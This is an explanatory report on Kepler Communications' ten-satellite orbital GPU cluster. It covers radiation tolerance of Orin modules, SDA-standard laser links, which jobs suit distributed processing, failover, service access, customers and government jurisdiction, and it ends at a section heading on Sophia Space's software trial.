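An operator can also slow the modules to 15 W each, at which point they would together use only 20 watt-hours during a 20-minute eclipse, and less urgent jobs could wait for sunlight. This would barely affect the ship detector, because one large Orin could process a day's images in about 500 seconds, using 8 watt-hours. It would have a greater effect on language models that run all day and on radar jobs that need heavy processing before detection can start. The satellite also has to radiate all of this power as heat, which may limit long jobs before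 the power supply does.

### What radiation does to the chips

Protons and heavier ions in orbit can disrupt or damage a chip. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) points out that radiation-hardened chips for spacecraft are expensive and several generations behind commercial ones. Orin is a commercial chip, so its performance in orbit depends partly on how well it happens to tolerate radiation.

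The most common problem is a flipped bit. A particle passing through the chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The consequences depend on which bit flips. An error in one pixel of an image usually does no harm, but an error in the tables that the operating system uses to track memory can crash the computer. A silent error, in which the program finishes normally but returns a wrong answer, falls between these extremes.

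In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) aimed a proton beam at three small computers running Linux and traced 133 failures to the part of the operating system where each began. On the most modern chip, about 90% of the failures began in the path to its built-in storage. In three cases the computer could not restart itself, because the restart needed the storage system that had just failed. The team switched off error correction and kept the machines under heavy load, so an Orin in orbit should fail much less often. None of the computers tested was an Orin, but the result suggests the processor may not be the weakest part of the system.

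Containers do not help with these crashes, because all containers on a computer share the core of its operating system, and a bit flipped there can stop every job on the module. Error-correcting memory helps more, because it stores extra bits that let the chip repair a single error. Memon and colleagues note that it cannot repair errors in the circuits that do the arithmetic or control the chip.

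*Mixed Software/Hardware-based Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) reports proton and heavy-ion tests of Orin itself. Under 200 MeV protons, Orin had a cross-section of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² for interruptions, which are faults that stop the system until something resets it. That is one interruption for roughly every 14 billion protons per square centimetre. The older Xavier, which OroraTech flies, was more than 100 times as sensitive.

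The interruption rate also depends on how many protons reach the chip. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) equates one rad, a unit of absorbed radiation, with 7.9 million protons per square centimetre in its test beam. Google expects about 150 rad a year in a sun-synchronous low orbit behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium. At that dose, protons would interrupt an Orin about once every 12 years and the whole cluster about three times a year. This estimate is rough because it mixes protons of different energies, leaves out heavier ions, and assumes shielding that may well be thicker than Kepler's.

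Radiation could also interrupt the storage drives. *Learning in Orbit*, the paper on the spacecraft that trained a model to find the Moon, reports radiation beam tests of four commercial drives, each attached to a small Nvidia computer. The two Western Digital drives stopped working a tenth as often as the others, and radiation permanently destroyed one drive from another maker. According to *Learning in Orbit*, the best drive is expected to hang about once every two years at an altitude of about 500 km, and each time the operator has to switch the computer off and on. Ten satellites with one such drive each would have about five interruptions a year, more than the estimate for all forty processors.

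Silent errors are worse for customers than crashes because nobody notices them. Google's test of its own AI chip, the TPU, produced one silent error for every 14 to 20 rad, but only one crash for every 5,000 rad. At 150 rad a year, forty such chips would together make roughly one silent error a day. An Orin is much smaller and should make fewer. *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) found errors inside the Orin's GPU and identified the conditions under which they appear. A customer with a light job, such as the ship detector, can run it twice and compare the answers.

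Latch-up is rarer and more dangerous. A particle switches on an unintended path between the chip's power supply and ground, and a large current flows until the power is cut. If that takes too long, the chip can burn out. Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues found no latch-up in Orin from particles that deposit less than 30 MeV·cm²/mg of energy along their path. Particles above that level are scarce in low orbit, so latch-up should not be a frequent problem for Kepler.

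Radiation also wears chips out. Trapped charge builds up in the insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. Published limits for Orin differ. The same team found that powered modules failed at 37,000 to 39,000 rad. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* (Slater, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) reports a limit of 19,000 rad for an AGX Orin module. One possible reason is that a module also contains voltage regulators and memory chips, which may fail before the processor does.

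The disagreement makes little difference for Kepler. At Google's 150 rad a year, a satellite would accumulate 750 rad over its five-year life. Even behind thinner shielding of about 4 mm, the total should stay below 5,000 rad, about a quarter of the lower limit. Aitech, a maker of rugged computers, also tested a complete system built around the Orin Industrial, and the system worked normally up to 10,000 rad, where the test ended (Oxford, 2025, *Radiation tolerant S-A2300 AI supercomputer completes LEO mission testing with successful results*). Radiation will probably interrupt Kepler's processors now and then, but it is unlikely to wear them out before the satellites retire.

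### Is it the largest cluster in orbit?

Çelebi (2026), in *Kepler Communications deploys first major GPU cluster in orbit*, stated as fact that the system was the largest compute cluster in orbit, while Developments Today attributed that description to Kepler. In its March announcement, Kepler made the narrower claim that it was the first to integrate constellation-scale computing into a commercial laser relay network.

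Kepler's ten satellites were never the largest cluster by number of linked satellites. The first 12 satellites of the obvious rival, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, also have laser links. The company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched them in May 2025.

Whether Kepler's cluster can perform more operations per second than the 12 Chinese satellites depends on which Orin module it uses, which has not been disclosed. The Chinese developers gave a combined speed of 5,000 trillion operations a second for the satellites. Kepler's cluster exceeds that if it uses the 16 GB Orin NX or anything faster, but not if it uses one of the three smaller modules. The developers also gave a speed of up to 744 trillion for a single satellite, which would make nearly 9,000 trillion for twelve, and only the three AGX versions would beat that. These comparisons assume that both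 sides count operations the same way. If the Chinese figures leave out sparsity and Nvidia's include it, Kepler's total should be halved, and even forty of the largest Orins would only just exceed 5,000 trillion.

Starcloud's satellite has a single H100 rather than a cluster, but it could still be faster than Kepler's cluster, depending on which Orin module Kepler uses. Forty Orin Nanos of either size would have a lower combined rating than the H100, but forty 8 GB Orin NXs, or forty of any more powerful Orin module, would have a higher one.

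Kepler's best case for having the largest computing cluster in orbit is its number of GPUs. It has forty, while Starcloud has one, and the Chinese developers advertised their system's speed instead of its GPU count. But the claim has to be limited to GPUs, or at least to processors that customers can use. Memon and colleagues write that SpaceX reportedly runs tens of thousands of commercial Linux computers on its Starlink satellites, many of which also have laser links. If every linked computer counted, Starlink's total would be far larger than Kepler's.

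The claim also dates from April 2026, and a total this small is easy to exceed. A single satellite with three H100s would have a higher rating than Kepler's whole cluster, whichever Orin model Kepler uses.

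## Moving data and work between satellites by laser

Kepler's forty processors fly on ten satellites thousands of kilometres apart, so how well they work as one computer depends on the laser links between the satellites. Customers also need a laser link to send data to the processors from another spacecraft.

### How two satellites make a laser link

A laser beam is so narrow that two satellites have to locate each other before they can exchange data. The Space Development Agency's *Optical Communications Terminal (OCT) Standard Version 3.2.0* (2025), a US military specification for such links, sets a minimum beam spread of 15 millionths of a radian, or about a 1,200th of a degree. At 4,300 km, roughly the distance between neighbouring Kepler satellites, a beam with that spread is 65 m wide.

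Operators on the ground give both satellites a start time and choose one to lead. Each satellite points its terminal towards the other's predicted position. The terminals cannot communicate yet, so they rely on synchronised clocks and a fixed sequence of steps. The predicted orbits and each satellite's estimate of its own orientation are inexact, so the partner could be anywhere in a small cone of directions.

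At the start time, the leader sweeps its beam through this cone in a spiral. When the beam crosses the second satellite, that satellite detects the flash and corrects its aim. The two then swap roles, and each round leaves a smaller cone to search. The time for a full spiral grows with the square of its radius, so halving the uncertainty cuts the search time to a quarter. The specification allows 100 seconds for the whole procedure.

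Once light arrives steadily at both ends, the terminals lock on and use each other's beam as a reference. Typically, a motorised mount follows the slow motion and a small, fast mirror cancels vibration. Each terminal also has to aim ahead of where it sees its neighbour, because light takes 14 milliseconds to cross 4,300 km and the reply takes just as long. During the round trip, the neighbour moves about 130 m across the line of sight, twice the width of the beam.

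The terminals then send data by switching their lasers on and off up to 2.5 billion times a second. Each uses its own infrared wavelength, so both can send at once. If one loses the other's beam, they return to the last stage of the search. If that fails, they repeat the whole sequence at the next scheduled time.

In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Mitry compared this to pointing a laser at a baseball 6,500 km away while moving at 7.5 km a second. A baseball is about as wide as the 80 mm opening of a typical terminal, but even the narrowest permitted beam is nearly 100 m wide at that distance, so the satellite only has to keep the baseball somewhere inside the spot. Because the beam is so wide, nearly all the light misses. The specification requires a laser of at least 2.5 W and an intensity of at least 25 microwatts per square metre at 5,500 km. At that minimum intensity, an 80 mm opening would collect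 about an eighth of a microwatt.

### The SDA standard

The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, wrote the specification so that terminals from different manufacturers could connect. It fixes the wavelengths, the search sequence and the data format. Kepler follows the specification because its customers fly their own terminals. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Connect* (2026), a sales brochure, lists a 15 kg terminal that draws 70 W and a 3 kg terminal that draws 40 W. Payload's *Kepler Communications*, an article that Kepler sponsored, notes that operators cannot add a terminal to a satellite already in orbit. The relay's customers therefore have to plan for a terminal before launch or put their sensor on a Kepler satellite.

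The brochure also says that the network works with all SDA-compatible terminals. That is probably too broad, because the SDA guarantees compatibility only between terminals that follow the same major version of its standard. Kepler's test satellites used version 2.1.2, which formats and protects data differently from version 3.2.0. Both versions require terminals that operators can reprogram in orbit, so new software might make the two compatible. It would still be safer for customers to check the version before they buy a terminal.

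The version also affects the speed. The sponsored article gives 2.5 Gbit/s for Tranche 1, and the brochure gives "up to" 2.5 Gbit/s. Under the SDA standard, this is the rate at which the laser sends pulses, and some pulses carry addresses, checks and error correction instead of the customer's data. Butterfield's *Optical Intersatellite Link (OISL) Standard Version 2.1.2* (2022) lists the usable rate for the older version, and the rate for the newer one can be calculated from the layout of each block of data.

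| Format, at 2.5 billion pulses a second | Usable rate | Time to send 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised rate, ignoring overhead | 2.5 Gbit/s | 32 seconds |
| Version 3.2.0 without error correction | 2.2 Gbit/s | 36 seconds |
| Version 2.1.2 | 1.5 Gbit/s | 52 seconds |
| Version 3.2.0 with half-rate error correction | 1.1 Gbit/s | 71 seconds |

No air disturbs the beam between satellites, so an operator can often leave error correction off. If Tranche 1 uses the newer version, 2.2 Gbit/s is therefore a reasonable estimate for a good link. The satellites Kepler plans for 2028 are meant to transmit at 100 Gbit/s, which would cut the time to send 10 GB to about a second.

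### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Kepler tested laser links between two Pathfinder satellites, launched in November 2023 with terminals from the German manufacturer Tesat. In June 2024, Kepler announced that the two had connected (*Kepler Validates SDA-Compatible Optical Technology For Space Data Relay Constellation*, 2024). The first file they exchanged was a photograph of Kepler's staff. According to SpaceNews, they later moved terabytes of data in tests lasting from seconds to hours.

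Kepler's engineers gave more detail at a conference the following January. In *Results of SDA-standard-compatible optical inter-satellite link testing*, Spicer and Lau (2025) reported links that spanned thousands of kilometres and lasted several hours, and said the time needed to connect was still falling. The team had calibrated the terminals' aim using the Moon and measured the satellites' orientation with star trackers, which are cameras that recognise star patterns.

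The tests are good evidence that a link can last long enough for a large transfer, but weaker evidence about its speed. Kepler announced "full link performance" under the SDA standard, but version 2.1.2 of that standard requires a usable rate of only 191 Mbit/s (312.5 million pulses a second) and makes the higher speeds optional. At that rate, sending 10 GB takes about seven minutes.

The same ambiguity affects the second test, in which a Pathfinder connected to a ground station that the French company Cailabs runs in Rennes. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Validates SDA-Compatible Space-to-Ground Laser Links with Cailabs* (2025) claimed "full" SDA data rates in several scenarios but gave no figure. A link to the ground is harder to maintain because turbulent air makes the beam flicker. *Demonstration of space development agency-compatible space-to-ground bi-directional optical links*, by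 Lehec, Rabault and colleagues, confirms that data went both ways and that the station used equipment to counteract the turbulence. Thick cloud still blocks the laser altogether, but the network also has radio downlinks that work through cloud, according to Kepler Communications' *US Brochure* (2026).

The third test connected a Pathfinder to an aircraft in flight. Payload's *Proven and Ready*, also sponsored by Kepler, identifies the aircraft as an MQ-9B SkyGuardian drone. General Atomics (2025), the American defence company that built the aircraft's terminal, reported that the two terminals found each other, locked on and exchanged data packets in both directions. It called the result a proof of concept and gave no speed or duration. This may be the most useful of the three tests for Kepler's customers, because the terminals came from different manufacturers, as they often will when a customer's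 satellite connects to Kepler's.

### The ring

Each of these tests connected only two terminals at a time. Tranche 1 is meant to keep ten satellites connected in a ring around the Earth. Each satellite has at least four terminals and needs two of them to link to the satellites ahead of and behind it. The others are free for customers' spacecraft, aircraft and ground stations.

Kepler Communications' *Application for Market Access Authority for a Non-Geostationary Satellite Orbit System* (2020) gave an altitude of 600 km, plus or minus 50 km, for an earlier design with 360 satellites. If Tranche 1 flies at 600 km, its satellites are 6,971 km from the Earth's centre. Ten evenly spaced satellites are then

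*2 × 6,971 km × sin 18° ≈ 4,300 km*

apart, and the beam between two neighbours passes about 260 km above the ground. The Earth blocks the view between two satellites at this height once they are more than about 5,700 km apart. A change of 50 km in altitude moves the spacing by only about 30 km and the limit by about 250 km, so the ring works anywhere in that range.

Mitry's 6,500 km therefore cannot be the distance between two satellites in the ring. The University of Toronto says it is the greatest distance at which Kepler's satellites can communicate. It is also the longest range in version 2.1.2 of the SDA standard, which is probably where the figure comes from. A Kepler satellite at 600 km could use a link that long only if the other spacecraft orbited at about 1,000 km or higher. Light would take 22 milliseconds to travel that distance.

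One ring cannot continuously reach every satellite in low Earth orbit. If a customer's satellite crosses the equator near noon and midnight, its orbit is almost at right angles to Kepler's dusk-dawn ring. At an altitude of 500 km, that satellite has a line of sight to the ring for at most about half of each orbit, near the poles, and then loses it for at least 24 minutes at a time. Kepler plans a second ring, nearly perpendicular to the first, to fill these gaps. The 95% availability figure in the *Kepler Connect* brochure is for this larger network, not Tranche 1.

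### From a customer's satellite to the ground

Suppose a customer wants Kepler to find the ships in a 10 GB recording stored on the customer's radar satellite. The radar satellite first connects to a Kepler satellite in its line of sight, which may take up to 100 seconds. Sending the recording at 2.2 Gbit/s takes another 36 seconds. The Kepler satellite can process the data on its own Orin modules or, if they are busy, pass the recording to a neighbouring satellite.

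The satellites route data much as the Internet does. They divide a file into small packets, each with the address of its destination, and every satellite on the way reads the address and forwards the packet. A satellite can forward the first packets while later ones are still arriving. If the next link is free, an extra hop therefore adds only the 14 milliseconds of light travel and the delay in the terminals, rather than another 36 seconds. The SDA standard allows the terminals up to 15 milliseconds to send and 15 to receive, so one hop takes at most about 44 milliseconds.

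When the ship positions are ready, they travel around the ring to a satellite in view of a ground station. In a ring of ten, that satellite is never more than five hops away, so the trip takes at most 0.22 seconds. This fits the "sub-second" delay Kepler advertised in 2024, which applies to a short message over links that are already running. The whole job takes minutes, mostly to connect, send the recording and process it.

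Mitry told SpaceNews in 2024 that the network would communicate with only one ground gateway at a time. The satellites follow one another at intervals of just under ten minutes, so a station near a pole has at least one of them in view for much of the day. But all the data then have to leave the ring through one satellite, which receives data from the other nine over two links with a combined capacity of about 4.4 Gbit/s. If each of the nine took in raw data at 2.2 Gbit/s, they would have about 20 Gbit/s to pass on, several times that capacity. Sending only the ship positions would use almost none of it. This is the best technical argument for putting processors on relay satellites.

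### Which jobs to spread over several satellites

The simplest job runs on one satellite. Once the ship detector has the recording, for example, it runs without the other nine satellites, and the laser links affect only how it receives data and sends the result.

Splitting a job between satellites helps only if it saves more computing time than moving the data takes. For the ship detector, sending an image to a neighbour doesn't help. The largest Orin needs about one second to search a 1 GB image, while sending 1 GB to a neighbour takes 3.6 seconds. The smallest Orin needs about eight seconds, but the satellite's four modules can share the image and finish in two. Spreading ship detection over the cluster makes sense only when different images arrive at different satellites, so that each can process its own.

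Language models are better candidates because they do far more computing per byte. Suppose a customer wants a 200-word description of each of 1,000 small pieces of an image, about half a gigabyte in all. One large Orin, at 11 seconds per description, would take three hours if it wrote them one at a time. Forty could do it in less than five minutes, and distributing the pieces would take only a few seconds. The 8 GB model takes about half a minute to send over one link, so it is better to install it on every satellite in advance. No module has to wait for another's output, so this kind of work suits a cluster with slow links.

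When several computers train one model, by contrast, each works through its own share of the examples, and then they combine their corrections to the model's parameters before continuing. For a model with one billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the corrections come to 2 GB. With an efficient method, each of ten satellites has to send about 3.6 GB per round, which takes 13 seconds at 2.2 Gbit/s. Over 100,000 rounds, communication alone would take 15 days.

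An H100 in a ground server can send about 450 GB a second to the other GPUs in the same server, around 1,600 times as much as 2.2 Gbit/s. It could exchange the same 3.6 GB in eight milliseconds and finish the communication for all 100,000 rounds in about 13 minutes. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each computer train alone for many rounds between exchanges, though this sometimes produces a worse model. Even then, a single server on the ground could do the same work faster than the satellites.

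When a language model is too large for one satellite, the delay between satellites limits its speed. To produce each token, the satellites have to run their parts of the model in turn, each passing its intermediate results to the next. These results are only some tens of kilobytes, so the capacity of the link hardly matters. If ten satellites share the model, each token requires one trip around the ring, which takes up to 0.44 seconds. The model could then write only about two tokens a second for one user, however fast the processors were. Even with 100 Gbit/s links, light would need 0.14 seconds to go around, which limits the speed to about seven tokens a second.

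### When a satellite fails

Kepler says the network can move work to other satellites if one becomes unavailable. This involves rerouting the data and running the job again elsewhere.

Rerouting is fairly easy after one failure, because data can still travel the other way around the ring. The failed satellite's two neighbours are so far apart (8,200 km) that the Earth blocks a direct link between them, so the ring becomes a chain of nine satellites. The longest route grows from five hops to eight, or about 0.36 seconds. A second failure in the middle of the chain would cut it in two, and the part with no ground station in view would have to wait for one before sending data down.

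Kepler could repair the ring by spacing the nine remaining satellites evenly. They would be about 4,800 km apart, well within range. This agrees with Mitry's statement to SpaceNews that the ten satellites include one spare. With eight satellites, the beams would pass through the upper atmosphere, less than 70 km above the ground. Seven satellites could not form a ring at this altitude.

To rerun the job, another satellite needs the same software, a free processor and the input data. The input is the hardest to replace. If the only copy was on the failed satellite, no other satellite can repeat the job, so the customer's spacecraft should keep its recording until it receives the result. A long job has to save its progress on a second satellite periodically, or it will restart from the beginning after a failure.

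For most jobs on this cluster, restarting after an interruption is good enough. The rough radiation estimates for processors and storage drives add up to about eight interruptions a year for the whole cluster, or one every six or seven weeks. A five-minute job that used every module would have about a one in 13,000 chance of being interrupted. Software faults and planned maintenance would add to that, but a customer could resubmit a job this short. The 15-day training run would have a roughly one in four chance of being interrupted by radiation alone.

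Kepler has demonstrated part of this. In 2024 it reached several satellites in real time through a single ground link, using standard Internet protocols, including one for logging in to a remote computer. That is direct evidence that the satellites can route data for one another. By contrast, Kepler's November 2025 launch announcement described computing distributed across the satellites as a design feature, and the Pathfinder tests moved files and packets, not running jobs. Sophia Space's software, deployed on several of the satellites in November 2026, is meant to coordinate such work. A convincing test of failover would be to switch off a satellite mid-job and measure how long another takes to return the correct answer.

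## Buying access, and who the customers are

Customers have to start with Kepler's sales team, and the company's brochures give no prices. In *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit* (Ladurantaye, 2026), Mitry compares his company to "Amazon Web Services but in space", though Amazon's cloud customers can rent a computer within minutes at a published hourly price.

### Four ways to get computing

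In April 2025, Kepler Communications offered to lease or sell computing hardware on its relay satellites. In March 2026, it added that several customers could run software on the cluster at the same time. Customers can also fly their own equipment as a hosted payload. Kepler's announcements don't include standard lead times, so the times below are estimates based on launch dates and past cases.

| Way in | What the customer controls | Time to start | Best for |
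|---|---|---|---|
| Lease hardware in orbit | What runs on the hardware during the lease | Weeks to months, if hardware is free | Regular work for a limited period |
| Buy a computing payload | What runs on it, and who else may use it | Months if it already flies, otherwise 2028 | Sensitive data, or reselling computing |
| Run software on shared processors | Its own program | Weeks to months | Tests and occasional jobs |
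| Fly one's own equipment | The design and use of the equipment | 2028 or later | Sensors and unusual chips |

In every case Kepler flies the satellite and controls its power, orientation and laser links, so even a customer who owns a processor depends on Kepler to keep it running.

Buying a processor makes sense only for a customer with years of work for it, because the hardware can't be brought back to Earth for repair or resale. Tranche 1 launched in January 2026 with a five-year design life, so a processor bought that December would have about four years left. A lease leaves more of the risk with Kepler, depending on the contract.

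A customer that supplies its own equipment can choose any sensor or chip that fits the satellite, but has to finish and test it well before launch. Kepler's next satellites are due in 2028. On Tranche 1, commissioning after launch took two months for the computers and seven for the satellites as a whole, so the customer may wait until late 2028 or later for its first data.

### From program to result

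Customers can start most quickly by running software, such as a ship detector, on shared processors, because the hardware is already in orbit. Kepler has published only parts of the procedure, but the hardware determines much of the rest.

The customer first packages the detector for the Orin. Kepler Communications supports CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, so a detector written for an Nvidia GPU on the ground should need only moderate changes. But the Orin has an Arm CPU, while most servers have Intel or AMD processors, so the customer has to rebuild the container for Arm. The container also has to work with the satellite's version of the Nvidia driver.

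Ground testing is relatively easy because anyone can buy an Orin. The customer can run the container on the same type of module, feed it recorded images, and measure its speed, memory use and power draw. Kepler has not publicly disclosed which Orin it flies, so it would have to tell the customer.

Next, Kepler uploads the container, which might be 5 GB with all its supporting software. Over a 10 Mbit/s radio link, that would take 67 minutes, or about seven passes over a ground station. If the supporting software is already on the satellite, the customer needs to send only the 11 MB model, which takes nine seconds. A laser uplink could send the full 5 GB in about 20 seconds in clear weather. Kepler reports that it has tested links with more than ten optical ground stations.

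Once the container is in orbit, Kepler has to keep it separate from other customers' programs, so that no program can read another's data or use so much memory or power that another slows down or crashes. In March 2026, Kepler described its platform as "designed to support" several customers at once with "trusted and secure isolation".

*Orbital Cloud Infrastructure*, a Canadian Space Agency funding record, suggests that the software for buying access was less mature. The agency agreed to give Kepler 500,000 Canadian dollars between September 2025 and February 2028 for software that lets customers request computing on the satellites, schedules their jobs and deploys them to free nodes. The project covers only "basic workload isolation" and ends with a demonstration on the ground. It leaves stronger security and full support for many customers on shared hardware to later phases. The funding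 programme is for technology that its developers expect to sell in five to ten years.

The two descriptions can both be true. Kepler could give each customer a whole module, which would keep customers separate without sophisticated software. Forty modules would be enough, since Kepler has about twenty customers and not all of them need computing. Separate modules are also safer than containers on one module, which share the core of the operating system. However, the ship detector would leave most of a large Orin idle. Until the scheduling software is ready, Kepler's staff probably assign many of the jobs by hand.

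The customer also has to reserve a laser link if the images come from its own satellite. Kepler's 2025 offer lets customers who lease or buy hardware schedule these links. The link and the processor don't have to be free at the same time, because the Kepler satellite can store the images, but an urgent job needs both within minutes. The ship positions then travel through the network to a ground station and on to the customer over the internet. The customer may also want to ask for a log of errors and restarts, because an empty list of ships could mean that there were no ships or that the program crashed.

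### Service guarantees

Customers receive "defined service level agreements" for availability and data delivery, according to Space Daily. These agreements normally state how often the service will work and what the provider owes if it doesn't. The University of Toronto's page on Kepler's 2023 funding round describes a broad version that covered communications equipment, spectrum licences, security, ground stations and edge computing.

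Neither description gives any numbers. The only availability figure in Kepler's brochures is 95%, for relay coverage on the larger network planned for 2028, and that would still allow 72 minutes a day without contact. Computing customers would also want a limit on how long a job may wait for a processor, because an urgent job could be delayed if a satellite's four modules are busy, even when the satellite is in contact.

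### When the service opened

Kepler has announced the opening of its service several times, each time making something different available. In April 2025, customers could place orders for hardware that was still on the ground.

In March 2026 Kepler opened what it called an "introductory" computing capability that let customers run software in orbit. According to a Kepler-sponsored article published in Payload before the launch, commissioning was due in early 2026. The computers were commissioned on schedule, but the full tranche was not ready until August.

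Kepler Communications' announcement on 24 August was mainly about its relay network, which it said was now delivering commercial service worldwide, with onboard computing and hosted payloads as part of the offer. The processors had already been available for five months. The change for computing customers was that the links to and from the processors were now part of a regular service.

Kepler also called this the first commercial space data relay service. That is too broad, because Airbus and ESA have run a laser relay through geostationary satellites since 2016, and Airbus sells the service. Kepler has a better claim to the first commercial relay network of laser-linked satellites in low Earth orbit that is open to other companies' spacecraft.

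### Axiom Space's two nodes

Axiom Space bought two computing payloads in April 2025, nine months before they flew, and has options to buy more from Kepler. It wanted to resell the computing, so it is both Kepler's customer and a provider with its own customers. Axiom Space (2025) called the payloads Orbital Data Center Nodes 1 and 2 and said they would "soon be open for business". The company had already sent a small Amazon computer to the International Space Station in 2022.

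Axiom's two nodes are probably among Kepler's 40 modules, but the companies' announcements don't confirm this. Kepler said every satellite carried computing payloads for customers, and that Axiom had bought the first of these payloads. This suggests Axiom bought Kepler's standard hardware instead of supplying its own. If a node is the full set of four modules on one satellite, Axiom owns eight of the 40, leaving 32 for everyone else. If the nodes are separate hardware, the ten satellites carry more than 40 processors.

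It is also unclear what the nodes have done. Axiom planned to use them to combine data from several sensors, detect threats, run language models and protect spacecraft from cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Kam Ghaffarian, said it had agreements with users around the world for cloud services, "not just demonstrations of capabilities". But Axiom named none of these users, and Kepler's announcements of March and August 2026 don't mention any job that Axiom has run. The purchase shows that a company was willing to pay for orbital computing before the nodes launched, but not how much anyone uses it.

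### Who the 18 customers are

The April 2026 figure of 18 customers most likely covers all of Kepler's services. Nexithon Technologies' *Kepler's $430M Series D Puts Optical Data Relay on Canada's Balance Sheet* (2026) gives a newer count of more than 20. Mitry estimates that defence ministries make up about 30% of the total and civil space agencies, including ESA and NASA, about another 30%. The rest are companies that buy computing, fly sensors or observe the Earth. If the total is 20, that makes about six defence ministries, six space agencies and eight companies.

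The earlier count of 18 customers is consistent with the newer count of 21. Since April, Kepler has announced agreements with Sophia Space, NorthStar and Vyoma, which would account for the increase if the earlier count included none of them. NorthStar and Vyoma track objects in space and agreed to put sensors on Kepler's satellites, so the newer count can't be limited to customers who only rent processors.

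Several of the named customers have bought something other than time on the forty modules:

| Customer | What it agreed with Kepler |
|---|---|
| Axiom Space | Two computing payloads |
| Sophia Space | A software test on Kepler's processors |
| ESA | A test of optical networking, worth 30.1 million Canadian dollars |
| Canadian Space Agency | A study for a future Earth-observation system |
| Defence Research and Development Canada | A demonstration of real-time communications for continental defence, including the Arctic |
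| NorthStar | Space-tracking sensors on Kepler satellites |
| Vyoma | Space-tracking sensors on satellites due in 2028 |

Ladurantaye also names OroraTech, the wildfire-detection company, as a commercial customer. Of these customers, only Axiom and Sophia have agreements mainly about computing in orbit. Others may use the processors too, especially if they fly sensors, and Axiom's own customers could be running jobs without being included in Kepler's count. The number of customers is therefore a poor measure of demand for the GPUs. Processor hours sold would be a much better one, but Kepler has not published them.

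Kepler's growth claim is harder to reconcile with these counts. Mitry told Ladurantaye that the business had grown tenfold "by every measure", including the number of customers. If Kepler has just over 20 customers, tenfold growth would mean it had only two or three in late 2025, then signed about fifteen in the five months to April 2026 and only a few in the next seven. Nexithon Technologies points out that Kepler's news release applies the tenfold figure to revenue in one place and to customers in another. The figure more plausibly refers to revenue, although Kepler has not published its starting revenue.

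### Government customers

If Mitry's breakdown is right, governments make up about 60% of Kepler's customers. Some of their money pays for research and technology tests, as with ESA's contract, so not all of their spending reflects demand for a regular service. But Mitry told Ladurantaye that Kepler had been selling a surveillance product to national defence agencies for some time.

The product is for detecting and tracking airborne threats. Ladurantaye says these move at Mach 15 or faster and includes fast jets among them, which must be a mistake, since no jet aircraft comes close to that speed. A missile at Mach 15 covers about 270 km a minute, so a defence customer may need processors and links immediately, even when other customers are using them.

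One tracking job could occupy all four of a satellite's modules and both of the laser terminals that the satellite doesn't need for the ring, so other customers need to know who has priority. A company that sells wildfire alerts can't wait an hour, as one that maps forests easily could, so it should ask whether a government job can interrupt its own and whether it would be compensated.

Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act also lets ministers order the operator of a licensed Earth-observation system to interrupt its service or serve the government first. The law covers a system's cameras and the facilities that process its raw data. It would probably apply to Earth-observation sensors on Kepler's satellites, but it is less clear how it applies to images relayed from a foreign satellite.

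Export rules are a particular problem for American defence companies. Giving controlled software or technical data to engineers in Toronto can count as an export under US law, even if the software then goes to orbit. Kepler Communications serves American customers through a US subsidiary with an office near Washington. This may simplify contracts, but the customer still has to find out who can see its software and data, and from which country.

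Customers have to trust Kepler more when it processes their data than when it only relays it. A relay customer can encrypt its data end to end so that Kepler can't read it, and US rules often don't treat unclassified data sent this way as exported. But a processor has to decrypt images before it can search them for ships, so the customer depends on how well Kepler isolates its data and on the people who have access to the satellite's computers.

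Kepler told DCD that governments could make their sovereign data more resilient by hosting it in orbit. A copy in orbit would survive a fire or flood on the ground, but other countries' laws could still apply to it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. For satellites that Kepler builds and operates in Toronto, that country is most likely Canada, whose public institutions also supplied about a third of Kepler's November funding. Mitry calls Kepler a "sovereign, neutral alternative", which may appeal to an ally that wants to depend less on American companies. But a European ministry's data on a Kepler satellite would still be under Canadian jurisdiction. If the ministry rented one of Axiom's nodes, a US court might also be able to order Axiom, as an American company, to hand over data it controls.

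## Running Sophia Space's operating system on Kepler's satellites

Sophia Space is one of the customers running their own software on Kepler's processors. Its program, SOOS, distributes other programs' work among computers on several satellites and is meant to keep that work going when one of them fails.

### The April plan

Under the April 2026 plan, Sophia would upload SOOS to one Kepler satellite by the end of the year and keep it there in an isolated container. The company would then try to start and configure it on six of the eight Orin GPU modules carried by two satellites. Six are enough to test whether SOOS can share work within a satellite and between satellites, which exchange data by laser.

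The container limits what SOOS can do. An operating system normally starts the computer and controls how programs share its memory and storage. On a Kepler satellite, another operating system does this, and SOOS has to use that system's core. In this trial, SOOS is therefore closer to the cluster managers that cloud companies use, which choose a computer for each program and restart programs that crash. Running SOOS in a container also benefits Kepler, because if SOOS malfunctions, Kepler can shut down the container and should be able to keep its relay service running.

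OCaml's *SpaceOS* describes an operating system for satellites with several users that does not use Linux. It separates programs more strictly than containers do by building on MirageOS, a tool that packages each application with only the operating-system functions it needs. The applications therefore share less code through which a fault could spread. But Nvidia's software for the Orin normally runs on Linux, so containers are more practical for Kepler.

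### Software in 2026, hardware later

EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) separates two parts of the agreement. The companies planned to demonstrate software and computing nodes over Kepler's network in the fourth quarter of 2026. They also said they would "explore" data-centre nodes on future Kepler satellites, which commits neither company to building anything. Some April reports, including those by SpaceNews and Norris, combined the two parts and gave the impression that Sophia would also put hardware on Kepler's satellites in late 2026.

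Kepler's next flights for customers' hardware are due in 2028, and even the earlier schedule published by Kepler Communications had them starting in 2027. In June, Sophia Space (2026) chose the satellite maker Apex to supply the spacecraft for a 2027 demonstration of its TILE modules. Sophia could therefore put only software on Kepler's satellites in 2026, and the computing nodes used in the demonstration on those satellites had to be Kepler's own.

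### Why a routine job is harder in orbit

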